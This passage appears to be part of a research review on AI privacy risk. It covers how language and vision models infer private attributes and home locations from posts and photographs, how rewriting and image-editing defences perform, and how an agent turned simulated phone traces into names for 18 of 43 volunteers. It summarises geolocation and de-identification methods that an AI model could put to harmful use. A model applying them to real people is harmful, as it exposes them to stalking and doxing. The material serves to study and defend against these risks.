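The 8% figure also overstates what any one model achieved, because it counts a person if any of the six succeeded. Suppose six models each place 2% of people within a kilometre. If they all succeed with the same people, the combined figure is still 2%. If their successes are unrelated, it is

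1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%.

Each model found, on average, between 22.5 of Anthropic's 135 people, if no two models found the same person, and all 135, if every model found everyone. That is 1.3% to 8% of the people in the test. The models probably overlapped a lot on the 95 people who gave explicit clues, since any model could look up a dormitory. Lucky guesses are more likely to differ between models.

An intruder could also run all six models, but would get up to six different answers and have no way to check which was right. Anthropic could identify the correct guess only because it already knew where each person lived.

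### Clues spread over many posts

A week of text leaves out much of what people share. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy and AI and found that fewer than 8% dealt with attribute inference, the gathering of scattered facts, or leaks by agents. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this gap with SopriBench, a test of what an intruder can learn from a whole account.

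The researchers first studied 318 real accounts on Instagram and Rednote, a Chinese platform for sharing everyday life, to see how private facts leak out. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to invent 50 people with 28 private attributes each, plan which facts each person would leak, and write ten ordinary posts per person that contained the clues. Seven annotators revised the accompanying images. The finished test has 500 posts, 1,569 images and 781 leaked facts.

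Of those facts, 8% appear explicitly, 28.6% are implicit, and 63.4% emerge only when an intruder combines several posts. These shares reflect how the researchers designed the test, so they don't show how often real accounts leak information in each way.

A simple count of correct answers would treat finding someone's country as equal to finding their address. Peng and colleagues therefore give each leaked fact j a sensitivity s_j from 1 to 5 and each guess a precision score g_j from 0 to 1. The exposure score is

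Σ g_j s_j / Σ s_j.

Suppose Hazel's account reveals her address, with a sensitivity of 5, and her favourite band, with a sensitivity of 1. If an intruder identifies the band but only the city of her address, which earns a precision score of 0.6, the exposure score is (0.6 × 5 + 1 × 1)/6, or about 0.67. The score would be 1 if every correct guess counted equally, however precise.

A model that read only the text scored 0.22. An agent that could also examine the images and use tools such as web and map search scored 0.44. The researchers' system, Argus, had the same tools and scored 0.55. Argus records uncertain ideas and returns to them when a later post provides more evidence. Its advantage over the simpler agent was largest for facts that required several posts, where Argus scored 0.56 and the simpler agent scored 0.39. Without the shared record of evidence, Argus's score on those facts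 fell to 0.38.

Argus also checks each idea before accepting it. When the researchers removed this step, the share of facts it got at least roughly right rose from 71% to 74%, but its exposure score fell from 0.55 to 0.50. Without the check, Argus made more guesses, but they were vaguer or concerned less sensitive facts.

These scores cover all kinds of private facts, so they don't show how often the systems found a home. The invented accounts may also be easier than real ones, because the model that wrote them planted clues for an intruder to find. That model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also one of the models that Argus used, and a model may be unusually good at recognising clues like its own. The test supports the claim that connecting posts reveals more than reading them separately, but it is weaker evidence of how much a typical account reveals.

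### Whether people can spot their own clues

Hazel could try to remove the clues before posting, but people find this difficult. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short comments from SynthPAI, a collection of artificial posts with labelled attributes. Each comment revealed one of eight attributes. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute. The researchers then told them the answer and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it.

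Participants recognised which attribute a comment revealed 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. Location was the easiest, at 67%. But they also often chose location when a comment revealed only a place of birth, so part of this success may come from a tendency to suspect location. It is also easier to know that a comment reveals a location than to know which words reveal it.

The rewrites blocked the inference in only 28% of cases, even though participants knew exactly what to hide. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded in 50% of cases. Rescriber, a tool that replaces personal details with placeholders or more general terms, found something to change in 78% of the comments. Among those, it blocked the inference 24% of the time with placeholders and 12% with general terms.

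One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz palace. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the halls, so a model could still infer Munich. A participant prevented this inference by writing about a man's ghost at a "local ghost story spot".

Some rewriting strategies worked much more often than others. In a sample of 124 rewrites, about 60% used paraphrasing, but only 37% of those worked. Replacing a detail with something more general worked 67% of the time, and deleting it worked 63%. Vaguer wording did best, at 71%, but few people tried it. The researchers selected similar numbers of successes and failures where they could, so these percentages are useful for comparing strategies but are too high as estimates of how often each would work.

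Rewording the complaint about the train in Hazel's post would do little to hide the home city if the post still mentioned the walrus. Changing "the overstuffed walrus" to "the exhibit he wanted" would remove the strongest clue and keep the point of the story.

### What automated rewriting can hide

Commercial anonymisation tools usually mask names, places, dates and similar items. When Staab and colleagues applied one from Microsoft's Azure service to the Reddit profiles in their study, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to about 55%. The tool could remove the name of a city, but it could not detect indirect clues such as the phrase "hook turn".

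In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) use language models to find and remove these subtler clues. One model tries to infer the writer's attributes and explains its reasoning. A second model rewrites the text to undermine that reasoning, and the process repeats. With Hazel's post, the first model might guess Lewisham because of the walrus, so the second would make the exhibit less specific. The first might then guess London because of the Tube, and the second would change that reference too.

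The researchers tested this on 426 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of all attributes from the original text, 66.3% after Azure's masking and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. When the rewriting model received explanations of the guesses, two rounds protected people better than five rounds without explanations.

For location, the benefit depended on how precise the answer had to be:

| Protection | Country inferred | State inferred | City inferred |
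|---|---|---|---|
| Azure masking | 59.2% | 14.3% | 24.6% |
| One round of rewriting | 61.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Two rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Three rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 1.3% |

Rewriting the posts almost eliminated correct guesses about the city, but models could still often infer the country. This may be partly because many people who write in English on Reddit live in the United States. An intruder can guess the United States without any clue in the text, and rewriting cannot prevent that.

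The comments gradually lose meaning with each round. Fifty participants rated artificial comments, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The score for preserving the original meaning was 0.79 after one round, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. Azure's masked text scored only 0.47 and was much harder to read. Each round with GPT-4 costs less than 3.5 US cents per comment.

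### Two newer rewriting methods

Two methods from 2026 try to change posts more selectively. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that identifies the words that most influence a model's guess and gives them to the rewriting model, along with the reasoning behind the guess. After this rewriting, Llama 2 13B, an older open-weights model, guessed locations correctly 6.9% of the time, down from 73.6%.

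The new method's advantage over the earlier one was less consistent with other models. When GPT-3.5 did both the rewriting and the guessing on one set of artificial comments, the new method lowered accuracy across all attributes to 27%, compared with 37% for the old one. But it also preserved the text less well, scoring 81 out of 100 compared with 92. When GPT-4o did both jobs, the old method was slightly better at hiding attributes, with accuracy at 26% compared with 27% for the new one. But on SynthPAI with GPT-4o, the new method was clearly better, with accuracy at 34% compared with 42% for the old one.

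Yan and colleagues also add a string of text designed to make a model refuse to answer. The string almost eliminated correct guesses by several open-weights models. Creating it requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which they did not have for closed models such as GPT-4o. An intruder could also undo this protection by deleting the string, which is not possible when the writer removes a clue instead.

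In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) present IntentAnony, a method that edits a post according to its purpose. It keeps the details that the writer needs to make a point and changes others that mainly help an intruder. If Hazel is complaining about trains, IntentAnony could remove her mention of the walrus, but it might have to keep it if she is recommending the museum, which could leave much of the risk in place.

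Shen and colleagues compared several methods on two sets of text, with these results for location and for how much of the overall meaning survived:

| Protection | Location inferred, first set | Meaning kept, first set | Location inferred, SynthPAI | Meaning kept, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 1.00 | 32.8% | 1.00 |
| Paraphrasing | 56.1% | 0.94 | 36.2% | 0.85 |
| Azure masking | 10.2% | 0.79 | 10.3% | 0.73 |
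| Staab and colleagues' method | 16.3% | 0.83 | 0% | 0.85 |
| IntentAnony | 9.8% | 0.96 | 13.8% | 0.98 |

IntentAnony preserved the most meaning on both sets, but it did not always hide location best. Paraphrasing barely helped on the first set and not at all on the second, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues found for human rewrites.

Azure's masking hid location far better here than in the earlier Reddit test, where GPT-4 still found about 55% of locations. The difference may come from the data. Shen and colleagues call their first dataset PersonalReddit, the name of the collection of real profiles, but they describe it as questions and answers. That description matches the artificial examples that Staab and colleagues released in place of the real profiles, which they kept private. Artificial comments may name places more directly, and masking works best on places that are named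 directly.

None of these methods guarantees protection against a stronger model or an intruder who knows more about the writer. They also have to consider the whole account. A tool that checked Hazel's posts one at a time might accept a post in March about having no Tube nearby and another in June about walking to see the walrus. It would need access to her earlier posts to detect the connection.

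If the tool runs on a company's servers, Hazel also has to send that company the text she wants to hide. Running a model on her own computer would avoid this. Staab and colleagues found that the open-weights model Llama 3.1 70B protected text almost as well as GPT-4, but it is too large for most home computers.

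## Finding a place from photographs

The best general-purpose models can locate almost a quarter of ordinary photographs to within a kilometre of where they were taken, using only the image. For about half, their estimates are off by more than 37 kilometres. The risk of revealing where someone lives depends on what the person photographs and how often.

### Clues in a picture without coordinates

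Phones often store a photograph's coordinates in the image file. Liu, Deng and colleagues write in *Mission* that Facebook and Instagram strip these coordinates from uploaded photographs but keep them in separate databases. Stripping them stops a stranger from reading the location directly, but the stranger can still look for clues to it in the picture.

Road markings, number plate formats, the language on signs and the side of the road people drive on can narrow the location to a country. Plants, roofs, building stone and terrain can suggest a region. A shop name or a tower at the end of a street may fit only one place. Georgia Tech gives an example from Radu Casapu, the world champion of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players locate Google Street View scenes. A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal to him. Trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed this to northern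 Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The flat, wide signposts, which are common in Spain but not in Portugal, then suggested Spain.

A model could treat Hazel's photograph of a steep street in a similar way. Tiled house fronts and patterned paving suggest Portugal, and granite walls make Porto more likely than Lisbon, where builders mostly used limestone. But many streets in Porto have all of these features. To name the street, the model needs a rarer detail, such as a particular church tower above the roofs, and must have learned where that tower stands.

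Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, collected the clues given in 596 answers from three models, all of which named the right metropolitan area. They sorted the clues into 102 kinds. The ten most common included architecture, vegetation, lighting, number plates, the text on street signs and the design of rubbish bins. This list may not match what the models relied on, since the Georgia Tech researchers found that models struggle to explain how they located a picture.

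Even a readable name can mislead a model. One photograph in Anthropic's September 2026 test showed a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town. Claude Mythos 5 used other details to place it correctly. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 focused on a better-known Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet then answered Wellington, and Opus answered Melbourne, Australia. The name alone is evidence for the better-known pub, so a model gets the location right only if it gives more weight to the other details in the picture.

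### A test on 6,000 photographs

Anthropic selected 6,000 photographs taken across the continents from a public Flickr collection, leaving out pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups. The models had no search engine or other tools. The table also includes the figures for GeoGuessr players that Anthropic used for comparison.

| Model or group of players | Median error | Within 1 km |
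|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division (top 0.01%) | 151 km | not given |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | 174 km | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | not given |

Results varied much more for photographs than for written posts. In the company's test on posts, Mythos Preview's median error was lower, at 20 kilometres, but all six models together reliably placed only 8% of people within a kilometre of home. A photograph seems more likely than a post to reveal either the exact spot or little more than the country. The tests are not fully comparable, because the posts all came from the United States and the models had to locate a home rather than a camera. Still, the pattern fits the prediction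 that risk is concentrated in traces with rare details.

The Flickr collection is public, so the models could have been trained on some of these pictures and their coordinates. Anthropic therefore also tested the models on images newer than their training data, and the results were similar.

### Are the models better than GeoGuessr players?

Anthropic concluded that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities" at locating outdoor photographs, but it did not test people on the same photographs. The human figures come from 458 GeoGuessr duels that Stanford researchers analysed in 2024. The players saw Street View scenes and could look around and move along the road, which gave them more information than a single picture. However, people on Flickr often choose to photograph landmarks, while a GeoGuessr round may show an empty road.

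A model's accuracy depends greatly on the kind of picture. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four collections of images in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, placed 19% of one set of Flickr photographs within 1 kilometre. On street views from around the world, it placed only 12% even within 100 kilometres.

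Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled the same Flickr set for *GeoCloak* and classed 53% of the pictures as deliberate photographs of world-famous landmarks. Across four collections, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city for 73% of landmark pictures and 48% of the others. It located 31% of landmark pictures and 16% of the others to within 1 kilometre. If Anthropic's sample has a similar share of landmark pictures, easier pictures may explain some of its models' lead over the players.

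The Georgia Tech researchers compared models with people more directly, using a test they built with Casapu and other top players, and found that models were almost as good as the world's best. This small gap hardly matters for Hazel, because anyone can ask a model to locate her photographs, while few strangers could ever have asked a champion.

### Bellingcat's unpublished photographs

Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using public sources, tested the claim on 52 photographs that had never appeared online and were chosen to be harder than those in its earlier tests. Each model was asked for one set of coordinates per photograph (Postma and Ramalho, 2026, *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*). Several models placed at least 10 of the photographs within a kilometre of the true location, and the best placed more than half within 25 kilometres. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and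 Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. No model came close to finding the exact spot every time.

These results agree with Anthropic's better than the two headlines suggest. Ten out of 52 is 19%, but with so few photographs the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11% to 32%, a range that includes Anthropic's 24%. The organisations mainly differ in what they need from a guess. An investigator who publishes a location needs the exact spot, whereas a stalker might be satisfied with the right neighbourhood for one photograph in five, provided he could tell which guess was right.

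OpenAI's o4-mini-high ranked first in Bellingcat's June 2025 test, which used 25 of the investigators' holiday photographs. Google's AI Mode led when the test was repeated two months later. The Global Investigative Journalism Network republished the later results as *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. One picture showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Only AI Mode named Noordwijk. Most of the older models chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort, where the Ferris wheel stands on a pier. GPT-5 was newer but did worse on this picture, choosing a beach in France in both its Thinking and Pro modes.

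### How the score changes the ranking

Postma and Ramalho ranked the models by two different scores. One is the GeoGuessr score, which the Stanford researchers worked out from the game. For a distance error of d kilometres, it is approximately

5,000 × e^(−d/1,493).

A guess that misses by 500 metres scores 4,998 points and one that misses by 5 kilometres scores 4,983, so the score barely distinguishes the right street from the wrong district. A miss of 200 kilometres still scores 4,373, but a miss of 2,000 kilometres scores only 1,309. A model therefore scores well mainly by avoiding guesses in the wrong part of the world.

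The other score is logarithmic and runs from 0 to 100. A tenfold improvement counts equally at any distance, so reducing an error from 5 kilometres to 500 metres raises the score as much as reducing one from 500 kilometres to 50. This score better reflects the concerns of someone who wants to hide an address.

Suppose one system places six of ten photographs within 400 metres and misses the other four by 3,000 kilometres, while a second system misses all ten by 20 kilometres. The first has a median error of at most 400 metres, and the second has a median error of 20 kilometres. But the second earns about 49,300 GeoGuessr points and the first only about 32,700, even though the first is far more dangerous to six of the ten photographers.

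Something similar happened in *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), a test by the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). Its fact-checkers used ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each taken in a different country. ChatGPT had the lowest median error, 0.39 kilometres, and placed six photographs within a kilometre. But GeoSeer, a commercial location service, earned the most points, followed by the Chinese chatbot Doubao, because both were more consistent, though less precise. The test used only ten photographs and was run once, so the order could easily change in a repeat.

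The fact-checkers also rated beforehand how difficult each picture would be to locate. They rated a picture of a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles the easiest, since it showed a landmark and a bus stop sign, but it came seventh in the combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. The picture with the highest combined score was taken in Spain. The fact-checkers had rated it moderately difficult, and all six systems placed it within a kilometre. Someone who checks a photograph by eye before sharing it may therefore misjudge how well a model can locate it.

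A seller's own figures need the same care. GeoSeer claims on its website to place 67% of the pictures in the Flickr set used by Grainge and colleagues within a kilometre of where they were taken. In a sample of that set, Wu and colleagues found that GeoSeer named the right city for only 31% of the pictures without famous landmarks. Unless the service has improved since their test, both figures can be right only if it places about 99% of the landmark pictures within a kilometre.

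In Anthropic's test, Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 had almost identical median errors, but Kimi placed about 1,000 of the 6,000 photographs within a kilometre of their true locations, and Sonnet placed about 590. Comparing only the medians would miss some 400 people whom Kimi's guesses put at greater risk.

### Selfies, homes and pictures with text

In a 2025 study by Grainge and colleagues, GPT-4.1 placed 61% of pictures within a kilometre of where they were taken, the best result of 25 models, on a collection designed to resemble social media. About 85% of those pictures contain text, such as a shop name, which can lead straight to an address. The same model placed 19% of Flickr photographs within a kilometre, which is probably a better guide to how it does on pictures without readable signs.

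The 61% is also less precise than it looks. The collection has 1,000 images, but all 25 models' scores on it are whole percentages, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had used every image. They probably used only 100. If so, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 70%, and GPT-4.1 beat the next two models, both at 60%, by one image.

Luo and colleagues came closer to testing whether a picture reveals where someone lives. For their collection, DoxBench, they took 500 photographs with iPhones in six urban areas of California. They staged more than 100 scenes, including selfies, and deliberately included details such as house numbers and number plates. One group of pictures showed a recognisable person in public, another showed a home or its immediate surroundings with no person, and a third showed a person at home. A small separate group contained reflections, modelled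 on the case of a stalker who found a Japanese singer's address from the reflections in her eyes.

The researchers counted a guess as precise if it fell within 564 metres of the true location, the radius that California's privacy law uses. In a city, a circle of that size can contain several thousand people. Gemini 2.5 Pro made precise guesses for 19.7% of pictures and GPT-5 for 17.4%, compared with 6.0% for 268 non-experts recruited online.

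Homes were harder to find than public places. The models' average success rate was about 11 percentage points lower for pictures of homes than for portraits in public, and about 3 points lower still when a person was also in the picture. Only 3.5% of the pictures with reflections led to a precise answer. Residential streets look alike, and a person can block much of the background. An average over all kinds of photographs therefore probably overstates how often a model can locate a home from a picture taken there.

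Refusals distort these results too. GPT-4o had the lowest median error of all, 0.40 kilometres, but it gave a usable answer for only 13% of the pictures. Counting all the pictures, it located just 6.0% precisely, the same as the human participants. To combine the two aspects, Luo and colleagues propose a score called GLARE:

100 × [H(v) + v × log₂(A / (π × m × a))].

Here v is the share of pictures for which a model gives a usable answer, A is the Earth's land area, m is the median error and a is the mean error. The logarithm measures, in bits, how much the answers shrink the area an intruder has to search, and each bit halves that area. H(v) adds at most 1 bit for the uncertainty about whether the model will answer. GPT-5 gave usable answers for 78% of the pictures, with a median error of 4.35 kilometres and a mean error of 11.26 kilometres, which gives 16.3 bits, or a score of 1,634. The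 human participants scored 1,310.

GLARE does not compare a model's results with a base-rate guess. All the pictures came from California, and knowing that alone would narrow the search area from the Earth's total land area by about 8.5 bits. A model that tends to guess California whenever a picture shows palm trees and wide roads would therefore seem better at locating pictures than it is.

Newer models have improved on these results. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) tested four models on the same 500 dashcam images from 18 European cities. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, placed 16% of the images within half a kilometre of their true location, while its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, placed 42%. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 40% within half a kilometre and 55% within a kilometre. The older finding that models do poorly on street views therefore no longer holds for large European cities, though it may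 still hold for rural roads elsewhere. The images come from a public research collection, so some of the improvement could be due to the models having memorised them.

### Captions and the pull of Seoul

People rarely share a photograph without words. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) tested how captions affect models' ability to locate a photograph, using KoreaGEO, a collection of 1,080 street views from South Korea. They gave ten models the image alone, then with a vague caption that might describe a mood or a convenience store, and then with a caption that named the place. OpenAI's o3 wrote the captions, and native speakers mistook 63% of a sample for human writing.

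| Model | Image alone, within 1 km | With vague caption | With place name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9% | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| o3 | 9.9% | 13.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 5.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 3.1% | 2.9% | 21.9% |

A place name made a huge difference, as expected. Vague captions improved results within a kilometre for four of the ten models and worsened them for the other six, although in theory extra details should help. The researchers suspect that a phrase like "a convenience store near a subway" led models to match irrelevant parts of the picture. A detail that fits thousands of places adds almost no information, but a model may still give it too much weight.

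The models also chose Seoul far too often, placing many pictures from medium-sized cities there. This kind of error is to be expected when the evidence is weak and one city dominates. Wang and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each model spread its answers. Gemini's answers were as varied as if it had chosen equally among 33 cities. For the open-weights model Qwen2-VL-72B, the equivalent number was below four.

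This bias can make a weak model look good. A quarter of the pictures were from Seoul, so a model that always answered "central Seoul" would place at least 25% within 20 kilometres, and more if any were from nearby satellite cities. Given only the image, the ten models placed between 28% and 42% within that distance. The researchers also took 270 new photographs in Seoul. GPT-4.1 nano placed 99% of these within 20 kilometres and Gemini placed 90%, although Gemini placed about twice as many within one kilometre. GPT-4.1 nano appears to have done well at 20 kilometres partly because it guesses Seoul so often.

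No model could have seen those new photographs, so they also tested whether the models were relying on memorised images. Gemini located 29% of the Street View images to within a kilometre and 24% of the new photographs, while o3's share rose from 23% to 28%. Memorised Street View images therefore don't explain the results in general.

All ten models date from April 2025 or earlier, and better ones may guess Seoul less often. The confusion over the Stags Head suggests that models still tended to guess famous places in September 2026. This tendency gives people in small towns some accidental protection. Overall, the ten models placed 37% of urban pictures and 14% of rural ones within 20 kilometres of the correct location.

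### One photograph and a home

Locating Hazel's photograph would reveal only that she had been in Porto. Luo and colleagues distinguish this passing risk from the lasting risk to a household. The passing risk can still be serious, for instance if the photograph shows that she is away from home or at a clinic.

Repeated pictures can show where a person regularly goes, because people keep photographing the places they return to. Luo and colleagues point out that photographing a morning coffee can reveal a routine. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) lists both identification and tracking among the risks of AI geolocation.

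The risk could grow quickly with the number of photographs. As a rough calculation, suppose a third of Hazel's photographs come from her own neighbourhood and a model places 24% of all her photographs within a kilometre of where they were taken. Each picture then has an 8% chance of pointing to the area around her home. If the pictures are independent, the chance that at least two do so is 19% for ten photographs and 84% for forty.

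A single guess about where a picture was taken may be wrong without any sign of it. An intruder can be more confident when guesses from two pictures match, because unrelated errors rarely point to the same neighbourhood, unless the model falls back on the same city centre whenever it is unsure. Dates also help, since a cluster of pictures from one week suggests a holiday, while a cluster that spans a year suggests a home, a workplace or a partner's flat.

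The calculation probably exaggerates the risk, since residential streets are harder to recognise. If the model succeeds half as often near Hazel's home, the chance for forty photographs falls from 84% to 48%. Her photographs are also not independent, since ten views of the same plain brick wall reveal almost nothing more than one view does.

### Editing out the clues

The simplest defence is to cover any text, but a strong model can still use other clues. KoreaGEO tested this by covering text by hand in 120 pictures of commercial areas. The share of pictures that Gemini placed within a kilometre of the true location fell from 23% to 18%, and GPT-4o's share fell from 13% to 9%, but o3's fell only from 17% to 16%, a difference of one picture. On the dashcam images, blurring text reduced the share that Gemini 3.1 Pro placed within half a kilometre from 40% to 38%.

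Another defence is an adversarial perturbation, a pattern of small pixel changes calculated to mislead a model. Ideally people would not notice it, but a pattern strong enough to hide the location often damages the picture.

GeoCloak combines perturbations with edits to specific objects. Wu and colleagues noted that a revealing clue may be a minor part of the picture, such as a small sign on the floor in Khmer script that points to Cambodia. One model lists such clues and tries to name the location. Another edits the picture, beginning with clues that reveal a lot but take up little space. It can erase an object, replace the text on a sign, swap a postbox for one from a neighbouring country or add a misleading detail. The system undoes any edit that alters the main subject or changes the picture too much overall. It repeats the process for up to 20 rounds, stopping earlier if the first model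 can no longer name the right country.

The researchers excluded pictures of famous landmarks, reasoning that people who share those usually want others to know where they are. For the remaining pictures, GeoCloak reduced how often an attacking model named the right city from an average of 41.2% to 9.9%. GeoShield and M-Attack, which use only perturbations, reduced it to 19.7% and 24.5%. They also damaged the pictures more visibly. On a scale from 1 to 5, two annotators rated the quality of GeoCloak's pictures 4.43 on average, compared with 2.53 and 2.63 for the other two methods.

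The edits hide location better than the perturbations do. On the Flickr set, edits alone reduced the share from 24.1% to 5.1%, perturbations alone to 15.4%, and both together to 4.0%. Removing a single object was often enough to hide the city. Hiding the country was harder because that information is spread over buildings, plants and streets, so the system more often had to replace text or add conflicting clues. The edited picture may then show a place that doesn't exist, which might not matter for a snapshot of lunch but would for a news photograph or a picture of a flat to rent.

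GeoCloak typically takes about eight minutes and costs $0.32 per picture. The user also has to give it the picture's true location, which a company will see unless she runs the system herself.

VeilLens, a system by Jin and colleagues, gives the user more control. She chooses how precise a location to reveal, and the system highlights the clues that would reveal more. She can accept or reject each change. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, then repaints the chosen areas, and the system checks again for remaining clues. In a study with 25 people, participants preferred the protected picture to the original in 71% of responses.

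### Whether the protection survives a change of model

A person who edits a photograph cannot know which model an intruder will use. GeoCloak used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the clues, and the researchers then tested the edited pictures on that model and four others. The table shows how often each model named the right city when given a simple request and no tools.

| Model | Original picture | After GeoCloak |
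|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.3% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.3% | 13.8% |
| o3 | 46.9% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 31.1% | 6.5% |

Most of the protection carried over to other models. Success fell by 80% for the model that had guided the edits and by 69% to 79% for the others. This makes sense because an erased street sign is missing for every model, whereas a perturbation exploits how particular models process images.

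VeilLens used GPT-5 to choose its edits. For comparison, Jin and colleagues asked GPT-Image-2, OpenAI's general image editor, to hide the location in a single step. The next table gives the share of dashcam images that each model placed within half a kilometre of their true locations.

| Model | Original | Text blurred | GPT-Image-2 | VeilLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.2% | 37.6% | 17.4% | 14.6% |
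| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.6% | 35.4% | 14.2% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.8% | 14.4% | 7.6% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4% | 9.8% | 4.8% | 1.2% |

VeilLens worked best against GPT-5.2, a close relative of the model that chose the edits. Against the Gemini models, it worked about as well as the general editor, which needs no special system. Both hid the exact spot much better than the city. The researchers had set VeilLens to hide the city, defined as anywhere within 10 kilometres of the true location, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still placed 36% of the protected pictures within that distance, compared with 74% of the originals.

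An intruder may also suspect that someone has edited a picture. When Wu and colleagues had models ignore clues that looked manipulated, the models named the right city for 15.9% of the protected pictures, up from 11.1%. They did slightly worse on unedited pictures because they also ignored genuine clues. Training a small model on protected pictures raised its success rate on them from 6.4% to 11.3%, still less than half its 24.5% on the originals.

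Neither study tested the models that led Bellingcat's ranking in October 2026, which might recognise a place from details that the defending model overlooked.

Even partial protection could help with a long series of photographs. If editing cut the model's success rate on each picture by three quarters, the chance that at least two of Hazel's forty photographs point to her neighbourhood would fall from 84% to 19%. At GeoCloak's typical speed and price, editing all forty would take her about five and a half hours and cost $13.

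## From a location to a named person

A model that correctly places Hazel in London has narrowed her down to one of about nine million people. The right borough leaves about 300,000, still far too many to identify her. A home address usually leaves two or three people, and public records often list their names. In 2026, researchers gave an agent three weeks of simulated phone positions for each of 43 volunteers, and it correctly named 18 of them. Other agents have used biographical details, without an address, to name people who posted under pseudonyms.

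As with the phone records, a trace that fits very few people leads to a name only if some source records the same details next to names. A directory lists people by address, a university lists dissertations by author, and many companies name their staff online. Nobody publishes a list of Londoners whose train was late three times in a week, so that complaint can't lead to a name by itself, even if few people could have written it. The city matters mostly in combination with other facts. If 40 people in Britain, including Hazel, have the same unusual job and two of them live in London, knowing her city narrows the intruder's list from 40 names to two.

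### 172 drivers and a free directory

*Inference Attacks on Location Tracks* (Krumm, 2007) was an early attempt to measure how well location data can be used to find a person's name. The 172 drivers worked at Microsoft or had a family member there, and each kept a GPS receiver on the dashboard for at least two weeks. Krumm's program estimated where each driver lived, for example from where the car ended the day, and then took the nearest name in a free online directory. The best of the four methods for estimating the home was within 61 metres for half the drivers, but no version of the program named more than nine drivers (5%) correctly.

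On many streets, 61 metres is several houses away. A commercial address service turned the estimates into the right home address for only 22 drivers, or 13%. Such services assumed that house numbers were evenly spaced between junctions, which they often aren't. Even when Krumm looked up the drivers' true addresses, the directory gave the right name for only 33% of them. It had no entry for 43% of the addresses and a different name for 11%, and the remaining 13% were in buildings with several homes.

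Multiplying 13% by 33% gives about 4%, close to the 5% that Krumm observed. This only roughly explains the program's failures, because the program searched the directory by position rather than by address. Still, it suggests that a perfect address service would have raised the success rate to about 33%, and a complete directory alone to only about 13%. Krumm also pointed out that an intruder may not be able to tell the few correct names from the many wrong ones.

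### A Swiss test with an agent

In June 2026, Thees and colleagues reported a similar test in which an agent did the searching. The 43 volunteers lived in Switzerland and had agreed to let the researchers try to identify them. The researchers did not select people for how visible they were online. Nineteen appeared in a public residential register, 32 had a LinkedIn profile, and 33 were named on a company's website.

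The agent saw only simulated movements. The researchers generated three weeks of phone positions around each person's true home and, for those who had one, true workplace. They added measurement errors, gaps and invented leisure stops, using as a guide a real file of smartphone positions from a data broker, a company that sells information about people.

The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. It estimated where the person lived and worked, matched those places to addresses, searched public sources for people linked to those addresses, and stopped if the evidence became too weak. It did not contact anyone or use fake accounts. The researchers, who knew the volunteers' names, searched the web themselves to establish which volunteers could be identified at all.

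| What public sources allowed | Agent gave one name | Agent gave a household | Agent gave neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| A household only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 19 | 5 | 19 | 43 |

The agent gave 19 names and got 18 right, which is 72% of the 25 people who could be identified and 42% of all the volunteers. In the other case, it matched a name to the wrong home address. For two of the five identifiable people it missed entirely, it had found the right name and then rejected it for lack of evidence. An intruder who accepted weaker evidence would have found at least 20 correct names, though probably more wrong ones too.

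Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. All 43 together therefore cost about $96, or $5.35 for each correct name.

Thees and colleagues compare their 72% success rate with Krumm's 5%, but only the 72% excludes people whom public sources could not identify. Among all participants, the success rate rose from 5% to 42%. Among those who could be found, it rose from about 16% to 72%, if the drivers whom the directory listed correctly count as findable.

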